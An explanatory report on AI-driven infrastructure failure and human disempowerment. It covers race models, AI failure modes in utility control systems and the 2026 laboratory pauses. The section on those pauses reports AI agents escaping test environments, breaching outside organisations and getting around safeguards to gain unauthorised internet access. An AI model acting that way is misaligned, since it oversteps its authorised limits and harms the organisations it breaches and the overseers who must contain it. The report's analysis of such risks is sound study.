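# Infrastructure Failure and Human Disempowerment as Outcomes of Deploying AI Without Adequate Safeguards

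## The two outcomes and the terms used to describe them

Infrastructure failure and human disempowerment are two of the large-scale harms that researchers associate with deploying AI without adequate safeguards. Infrastructure failure means that the systems supplying power, water, communications and payments stop working, perhaps over so wide an area or for so long that society cannot rebuild them. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to decide what happens to them, which could happen even if these systems keep working.

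A grid operator puts an AI controller in charge of matching electricity supply to demand across a region. Faulty sensors send the controller wrong readings, and it disconnects healthy lines. The remaining lines overload, and within minutes the region loses power. Water pumps stop, phone masts run down their batteries and shops can't take cards. The failure is obvious to everyone, and engineers start work on it at once.

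The other case is set in a rich country some decades from now. AI systems run its companies, draft its laws and set its budgets, all better than the people they replaced. No infrastructure has failed, and citizens live long and comfortable lives. They still vote, but ministers can't follow the reasoning behind the policies they sign, and no election has changed anything important for years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the permanent loss of any real human influence over where civilisation goes as a catastrophe in its own right, even if people remain numerous and prosperous.

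### The basic terms

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would quickly endanger life or the economy, such as power, water, telecommunications, transport and payments. Much of it depends on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. A program that opens a valve or trips a circuit breaker is OT, while the same utility's email and billing systems are office computing. A mistake in OT moves water or current and can wreck equipment before anyone notices, whereas a wrong invoice can be corrected later.

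An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with software tools or equipment, with limited human direction. It picks a step, takes it, checks the result and carries on without asking for approval each time, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the freedom an operator grants an agent from how reliably the agent uses it. A firm may give broad permissions to a system that does badly at long tasks, or keep a very capable one under close supervision. They also point out that a narrow capability can have large consequences if it acts through a powerful interface. The controller in the grid case therefore has to be connected to the breakers, but it need not be an agent or generally intelligent.

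In practice, the distinction between an assistant and an agent is unclear, even at the companies that build the models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Both estimates are uncertain, and outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

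Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence what happens to them. In this report, the word refers to humanity as a whole unless the context shows otherwise. Disempowerment could happen through an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes, or gradually, as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. People might lose influence relative to AI systems while growing richer, or they might lose it in absolute terms, to the point of lacking the means to feed themselves.

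People can delegate decisions without being disempowered. They already delegate to pilots, surgeons and central banks, and few could explain how their tap water is cleaned. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the test is whether people can still, through their institutions, shape the goals that matter, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. The citizens of the rich country can still vote, but they fail this test because their votes no longer change anything that matters.

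A safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal measure that prevents, stops or limits harm from a deployed AI system. A test before release counts, and so do a manual override, a liability law and the diesel generator behind a hospital. "Without adequate safeguards" can therefore mean several things, and a deployment may have one of these gaps and none of the others:

- Nobody has tested the system under the conditions it will meet. The grid controller may have passed every trial because every trial used working sensors.
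- Nobody monitors what the system does, or the people who monitor it can't tell a bad action from a good one. The ministers in the rich country are in this position.
- People can see that the system is going wrong but have no way to override it. It may act faster than they can, it may lack a manual mode, or the law may give them no authority to intervene.
- People can switch the system off, but no fallback remains. The staff who once did the work by hand have left and the old equipment has gone for scrap.

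A missing fallback is easy to overlook because a system can pass every test and have an excellent off switch that its operator still can't use. Some evidence suggests that firms neglect fallbacks. The IT company Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. According to the Russian trade outlet Sostav, 90% of them said that the ability to work with different AI models and suppliers mattered to their investment decisions, but only 7% of companies had plans for keeping operations going through a change of supplier. The survey was run by a vendor and covers business software, so it doesn't show what power or water companies do, and losing an AI supplier for a week is less serious for an office than losing water is for a town.

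### When a catastrophe is existential

Both outcomes appear in the literature on existential risk, where "catastrophe" has a stricter meaning than in ordinary speech. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out the definitions that most of this literature relies on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's 2020 definition is shorter: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers the two essentially equivalent, because extinction also destroys potential and Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life".

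Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) divides existential catastrophes into three kinds, according to the future humanity is stuck in. The first is extinction, in which no humans remain. The second is unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilisation. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives, but in a terrible form "with little or no value" and with no way out.

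The grid case falls far short of all of these. An infrastructure failure would count only if it caused unrecoverable collapse or extinction, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress how much more an argument for extinction has to show. Human populations are spread across the globe, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and can survive without intact modern institutions. Even if a process destroyed every power grid on Earth, it would take some further mechanism to kill everyone who was left.

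Disempowerment could be an unrecoverable dystopia, but Ord's dystopia has little or no value, and the citizens of the rich country are healthy and comfortable. How much they have lost depends on how much self-government matters to a good life compared with comfort. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the label by listing permanent disempowerment separately from extinction and irreversible collapse, but they concede that calling it existential involves a judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A more practical argument for calling it existential, even if self-government has no value for its own sake, is that people who can't change course have no remedy if the systems in charge start to treat them badly. The strength of this argument depends on how likely that is, and a comfortable first few decades would be little evidence either way.

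A global catastrophe differs from an existential one in that recovery is possible, regardless of the death toll or how long the disaster lasts. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as recoverable even if it lasts for generations or centuries, provided survivors can keep or regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. Recovery need not restore today's institutions or technology. Two disasters with similar immediate losses could therefore be classified differently if only one spared the knowledge and organisation people need to rebuild. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws the same distinction for AI systems that escape human control. It reserves "strict" loss of control for harm that nobody can contain, notably extinction, and calls the less absolute forms "bounded".

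Because "possible" is ambiguous here, Greaves proposes to understand humanity's potential as expected value, meaning the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. She imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Under her definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if the dictatorship is later overthrown. If potential were the best future still open to humanity, the dictatorship would have destroyed none of it, since a good future remains open, and Greaves thinks this is the wrong answer.

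Sienicki and Sienicki use a stricter definition, in which irreversibility depends on what actually happens. A low estimated chance of recovery means that the risk of permanent loss is high, but not that the loss has occurred. The disagreement would matter a good deal to people living under the dictatorship who wanted to know whether to call their situation hopeless. It matters less to someone deciding today whether to connect a controller to the grid, who has only probabilities to go on under either definition.

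A little arithmetic from Sienicki and Sienicki shows how the two outcomes enter an estimate of total risk:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" here means an AI-related disaster on the scale of civilisation. Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment after such a disaster. For illustration, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a Q of 95% would contribute 0.5% to the sum (10% × 5%). Infrastructure failure belongs to this part of the sum, and anything that helps survivors rebuild reduces that part. Gradual disempowerment without a disaster belongs to the last term, and better recovery plans for the grid would barely change it. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these quantities, but they argue that dropping the last term means assuming its probability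 is zero.

This report separates the two outcomes only for convenience, and their causes can overlap. A disaster might speed up disempowerment if a frightened government gave emergency powers to automated systems and never took them back. Collapse can also happen gradually, so the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, which comes from one abrupt event, from "accumulative" risk, which comes from smaller harms that weaken society until it collapses.

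### AI agents in late 2026

AI agents are now good at long, well-specified tasks, above all in software, and much weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Their progress is usually measured by METR's 50% time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of about four months. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff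 found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google that agents there manage far shorter tasks than such benchmarks imply. Adoption is wide but mostly shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. McKinsey's August survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui's *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, against 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The trade publisher PYMNTS puts adoption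 at 89% of large American companies, but it counts any use of agentic AI, and only 20% of those companies would let an agent complete tasks with approval or act independently.

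## Why AI is deployed before its safeguards are ready

Most companies still don't let AI agents act alone, so connecting one to a power grid before its safeguards are ready needs explaining. The usual explanation is competition. Safeguards take time and money, and a firm that spends both may lose to a firm that doesn't. The argument is strongest for AI developers, but it also applies, with less evidence, to the firms and states that use AI.

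### A model of the race between developers

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and going from complete safety to none raises its score as much as one extra unit of capability would.

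The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team can then afford some safety, up to the point where the runner-up would rather cut its own precautions and overtake than let the leader finish. If the leader's safety is s and its lead is Δ, the runner-up has to go just below s − Δ to overtake. That number is also its chance of success, and so its expected payoff. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the runner-up. Holding back is the better choice as long as s − Δ is no greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies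 to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore settles on:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The runner-up could overtake only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. A safety level of 0.6 would be better for both teams, but the runner-up would then gain by overtaking. It could do so with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4, whereas letting the leader win would bring it only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

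When capabilities are public, having more teams raises the risk of disaster because the two most capable teams are usually closer together. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams merge, share technology or build trust.

In the same two-team race, the chance of disaster drops to 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, which suggests that publishing test results could increase the risk. In contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't bargain,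 while firms that watch each other over time can slow down together if each can see that the other is doing it. The second situation is closer to how the laboratories compete, although outsiders may see a new capability only when a product ships. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in its own model of the race.

Racing can also make safeguards inadequate even when developers don't cut spending on them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a scheme from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it can safely handle more capability than it has built. A race shortens the time that researchers have with each generation of models before the next arrives, so they will probably know less about how to control a model of any given capability.

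### What the model leaves out

The 2013 model assumes that one team wins everything, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that skipping precautions always saves time. In practice, AI companies sell competing products at the same time, and the company in second place can be very profitable. The model also leaves out courts, customers and regulators.

Liability gives a firm a reason to keep its precautions even when it is behind its competitors, because it expects to pay for any damage it causes. This works for harm that the firm can afford to pay for. Liability adds little incentive in the disaster that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because the winner would end up with nothing even without it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants regulation as well as liability, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not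 enough.

If customers refused unsafe products, the model would change more deeply, because precautions would then help a team win. Amodei hopes for something like this and calls it a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi accepts that this happens but doubts the benefit outweighs the harm, because Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

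Suppose a regulator requires every team to maintain a safety level of at least 0.5. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can now go up to 0.7, compared with 0.2 without the rule, because the runner-up would have to break the rule to overtake. But the rule has to bind the runner-up too, which is hard if the runner-up is in another country.

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind pushed participants towards unsafe choices, much as the model would predict for a runner-up. However, that finding came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers hadn't preregistered. The race was also short, and the risk fell only on the participant who took it. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents an earlier theoretical model that makes the same assumption about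 risk. That assumption is reasonable when an unsafe product ruins the company that made it, but a regional blackout mostly hurts other people.

### Competition between the firms and states that adopt AI

Competition between developers determines how safe a model is when it goes on sale. Its buyers then decide what to connect it to and which of their own safeguards to keep. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that competition distorts these decisions too, and that the result may be in nobody's interest. Companies automate work and come to depend on AI because their rivals do, and armed forces hand decisions to AI for fear of being slower than an enemy.

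Suppose two haulage companies supply the same towns. One lets an AI agent plan its routes, dismisses the staff who used to do it and cuts its prices. The other has to do the same or lose its customers. Soon neither can plan its routes without AI, and if both agents fail in the same week, the towns suffer much of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three parts of the incentive to race: firms prefer early gains to later ones, they don't bear all the harm from a disaster, and they compete for a prize. The first two apply to the haulage companies as much as to a laboratory, even without an all-or-nothing race.

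This is mostly a forecast so far, because most firms still use AI only lightly. Many power and water companies are also local monopolies, so no rival can undercut them. They still face pressure to cut costs, and control room staff who are rarely needed are an obvious target, but a regulator can resist that pressure more easily than it can resist a price war.

States may each accept a great deal of danger to avoid coming second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the 2013 model, this is a race with very high enmity. Some public statements fit that description. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's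 *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

The American government has sometimes slowed deployment, however. According to Fortune (2026), export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks that summer, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government that fears losing the race may still hold back a model it considers dangerous in the wrong hands.

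### What the laboratories did in 2026

This year's events partly test the race argument, and the first major one supports it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the original version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). An executive gave the same reason in a remark that Semafor repeats, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

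Competition is a plausible explanation for why Anthropic gave up the pledge, though a company's stated reason can also be a convenient one. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on caution, so it had something to lose by abandoning the pledge.

In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work after their models breached other organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The trade publication PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams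 the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The company said the pause set it back against competitors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). In that case, a safeguard worked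 as intended before release.

Employees of leading AI companies say that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone. In late July, 1,134 of them signed a letter saying so, called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the number soon passed 1,200. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

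Amodei signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" could make the risks worse and that developers had to slow the improvement of their models. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, and gave the Hugging Face breach as one of his two main reasons. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the point about commercial incentives but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown would benefit a company in that position, whatever its motives, and Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself.

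On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the purpose was to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei denied any incident or credible concern about one. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

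It is hard to judge from outside how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, though dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work and more than 100 other employees were to follow. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the company also published a notable cryptography result that day, so the rise doesn't show that the market rewards caution.

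Even a sincere delay fits the 2013 model, in which the leader uses part of its lead to work on safety. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that is a few months ahead can delay by six weeks and still lead, especially if its main rival has just lost time too. He still considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

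Two laboratories paused several times in five months, which refutes the strongest form of the race argument, that no laboratory can ever slow down alone. The pauses are still consistent with the more modest claim that competition keeps precautions below the level developers would otherwise choose. They lasted weeks rather than years, and OpenAI is asking for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones.

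Most of the pauses also followed incidents, roughly as Fudenberg and Koh's model would suggest. In that model, firms keep racing while the shared risk is low and stop when it is high, and a serious breach is a good reason for a firm to raise its estimate of the risk. Such restraint protects infrastructure only if small failures come before large ones and people recognise them as warnings. The pauses came from developers, and a pause in training doesn't stop a utility from connecting its control room to a model that is already on sale. Gradual disempowerment may never produce a warning like the Hugging Face breach, because each step can look like an ordinary improvement in service.

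## How AI in control systems can fail without an attacker

The danger of connecting AI to a utility's control systems depends mainly on where the AI is placed and whether it can change anything itself. A model that predicts when a pump will wear out may lead the utility to waste money on spare parts, while one that sets the pump's speed can flood a street. Bad data, an unfamiliar situation or a mistake in the settings can make either model fail without an attacker.

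### What AI does at each level of a plant

Engineers often describe an industrial control system with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses these levels to show where critical infrastructure already uses AI or could use it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published this guidance in December 2025 with partner agencies in the US and six other countries.

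| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors and other field devices | The devices supply data for training models and for spotting unusual readings |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate a process automatically | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory software and operators' screens for one process or line | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
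| 3 | Site-wide monitoring and records of past operation | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents streamline office work, and other AI tools search plant and office data for threats or inefficiencies |

From level 0 to level 3, the AI usually consists of predictive models, which take in measurements such as temperature or vibration and return a number or a category, for example the probability that a bearing will fail within a month. Engineers can check that output against physical limits and, later, against whether the bearing failed. Language models are mostly used in the offices above, sometimes on data exported from the plant. They are much harder to test because they can produce anything that fits into text, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question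 may get different answers.

Agents add a further difficulty because they act repeatedly. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors can build up from one step to the next and that some actions are irreversible. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its own mistakes, it will finish a 50-step task without an error only about 60% of the time. Agents that check their work should do better. But agents also work in groups, where a small error can spread because one agent's output becomes another's input.

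The division between plant and office is less clear in practice. CISA notes that vendors increasingly build AI into the devices themselves, including models that predict how a grid's frequency will behave, and that some of these devices need an internet connection. Errors from office AI can also reach the machinery through people. An engineer might ask a language model for a pipe's maximum pressure, get an invented figure and type it into the alarm settings, which would put the error at level 2 even though the plant has no AI there.

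### How these systems fail

A predictive model learns how a plant behaved when the data were collected. As the plant changes, the model becomes less accurate, which engineers call drift. If a factory that used a third of a town's water closes, a model trained on earlier years will overestimate the town's demand. Nothing crashes and no error message appears, because the model still returns a plausible number. The model may also be least reliable in emergencies, when operators most need it, because emergencies are rare and the training data contain few examples of them.

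False alarms are a problem even for accurate models. Suppose a model checks 1,000 machines a day, and one of them is about to fail. The model detects 99% of failing machines and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. On an average day it will raise about ten false alarms (999 × 1%) for each real one, so more than 90% of its alarms will be wrong. CISA expects false alarms to cause needless shutdowns and to distract operators, who may then make mistakes. A utility can reduce false alarms by making the model less sensitive, but the model will then miss more real faults.

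Language models can also "hallucinate", or produce false statements that look plausible. CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. "Safety" here means only preventing physical harm to people and property, and CISA does suggest using language models to plan maintenance and automate routine tasks. It bases its judgement on how these models behave in general rather than on measured failure rates in power stations or waterworks, so better models could weaken it. But better models would still have to meet the strict certification standards for safety equipment, and CISA doubts that AI systems can always do so.

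Opacity slows repair after a failure. An engineer can usually find the rule that made a conventional controller shut down a pump, but a neural network has no such rule to look up. Staff may therefore have to choose between restarting a system that could fail again and leaving customers without water while they investigate. Researchers are developing tools that explain a model's decisions, but CISA considers it an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology.

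AI can also link parts of a system more tightly. When a person reads a forecast every hour and types in new settings, the delay gives someone a chance to notice a number that looks wrong. Software that passes the forecast straight to the machinery removes that chance. CISA therefore lists a higher risk of cascading failure among the effects of unreliable AI, and it advises particular caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

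### From a wrong forecast to a tripped line

A made-up example shows how these weaknesses can combine. A district gets some of its electricity from a local power station and the rest over two lines from the national grid. Each line can safely carry 500 megawatts (MW). The grid operator limits planned imports to 500 MW in total so that if one line fails, the other can carry everything.

An AI model might forecast that electricity demand this evening will reach 900 MW when it will really reach 1,100 MW, because a large data centre opened nearby after the model was trained. The operator should catch the error by comparing each day's forecast with actual demand. A week of similar shortfalls would be a good reason to retrain the model or return to the old forecasting method.

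If nobody makes the comparison, scheduling software uses the forecast to choose a set-point, the target output that the power station's controller maintains. It picks 450 MW and leaves 450 MW to import. An automatic check for impossible set-points won't catch the error, because 450 MW is a normal output for this station. An engineer who reviewed the schedule and knew about the data centre might well question it.

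By evening, the district is importing 650 MW. Each line carries 325 MW, well below its limit, and nobody has lost power, but the operator no longer has its safety margin. Meters on the lines measure the actual flow, so an alarm on total imports should go off no matter how wrong the forecast was. The control room could then raise the station's output, but staff who have already dealt with 40 false alarms that shift may not react in time.

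Then lightning disables one of the lines. The other would have to carry all 650 MW, so its protective relay disconnects it before it overheats. The district now has 450 MW of supply for 1,100 MW of demand. Unless automatic equipment immediately cuts off well over half of that demand, the power station will shut down too.

The blackout required the AI's mistake, several missed checks and a lightning strike. Suppose the forecast comparison, the schedule review and the import alarm each miss one such error in ten. If they fail independently, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. Many more errors get through if the checks share a weakness, for example if the import alarm uses predicted flows instead of metered ones. A fourth check that relied on the same forecast would add little protection.

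### Rare errors across many sites

Even a very reliable model will make many mistakes if enough sites use it. Suppose 1,000 sites each let a model make a decision every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and one decision in 100,000 is wrong:

1,000 sites × 288 decisions × 1/100,000 = 2.88 errors a day

That is about three errors a day and just over 1,000 a year. If other safeguards stopped 99% of them, about ten a year would still reach the equipment, though many of those might do no harm.

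Tests at a single site would probably miss the problem. One site would average an error every 347 days, so a 30-day trial would have about a 92% chance of showing none. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a utility would need roughly 300,000 decisions without a mistake. One site would take almost three years to make that many. A thousand sites would take about a day, but the model would already be in use at all of them. Simulation can produce the decisions much faster, but only for situations its designers thought to include.

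The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If every site uses the same model and the weather is unlike anything in the training data, all 1,000 sites could make the same mistake within five minutes. One such event every 347 days gives the same average of 2.88 errors a day. Repair crews could cope with three scattered errors a day far more easily than with 1,000 at once.

The error rate in this example is invented, and a human operator making 288 decisions a day would probably get one wrong much sooner than the model. AI could therefore reduce the total number of errors and still make the worst day worse, because operators at 1,000 sites rarely all make the same mistake at the same moment.

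### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft, the American air traffic control system and JPMorgan Chase suffered serious outages between 12 and 16 November 2026, and some people suspected AI had caused them. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact believed "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Mullin himself described the incidents as unrelated. The findings published since point to ordinary faults.

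A failure at Microsoft that began on 12 November disrupted email for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle traffic for Exchange Online, its email service. A July fix introduced the defect, which caused no visible problems for more than three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft's tests missed it because they used different traffic patterns and less powerful hardware.

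Three conditions then coincided: some servers were offline, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak. As servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to the others, which froze in turn. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding. Engineers struggled to bring them back because the waiting traffic overwhelmed each server that returned. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

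On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. Its network had become unstable at 17 of its 22 en route control centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic didn't resume until 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician for the contractor L3Harris had failed to install new communications equipment in Arkansas on 21 October, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The technician tried again on 13 November, not realising that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, and signals flooded the network until it shut down.

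The FAA based its conclusion of improper configuration and a bad installation on a preliminary analysis that was still under evaluation, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris puts more weight on an incompatibility between two types of router. The two accounts differ over who was at fault, but neither involves AI. On 14 November, before investigators had found the root cause, Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

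JPMorgan Chase's problems lasted from the morning to the evening of 16 November. The bank blamed a software bug, and Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official, quoted by Fox Business, who traced it to a software release earlier that day. Customers of other banks also had delays sending money to Chase accounts or receiving it from them.

These findings leave little room for the superintelligence theory, which would have to explain a forced router installation and a defect that had gone unnoticed since July. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the cluster to organisations patching and upgrading their systems at the same time, according to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*. But three outages can't show how often AI tools bring systems down. People and AI coding assistants can both introduce software bugs, and the JPMorgan Chase statement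 quoted in The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions* doesn't identify the bug's origin.

The outages are still useful evidence about the systems that AI is being added to. Microsoft's tests didn't match the conditions its servers later faced, and an AI model can pass every trial and then fail for the same reason. Microsoft's automatic rerouting, meant to keep the service running, spread the overload faster than engineers could contain it. Both problems could remain even if an operator fixed every weakness specific to AI.

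### Gartner's prediction for 2028

Gartner (2026), a business and technology consultancy, predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In its example, a model that balances supply and demand on a power grid misclassifies demand as instability and disconnects whole regions unnecessarily. This is plausible given the weaknesses that CISA describes, but that doesn't show how likely such a shutdown is or when it will happen.

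Gartner's announcement gives no probability or method for its prediction, and refers clients to a separate report. It also doesn't specify how large or long a shutdown must be, so an hour-long regional power cut might or might not count. The prediction covers robots, drones and factory equipment as well as utilities. Gartner sells advice to the security chiefs the announcement addresses. The prediction is best read as a consultancy's opinion that the risk deserves attention.

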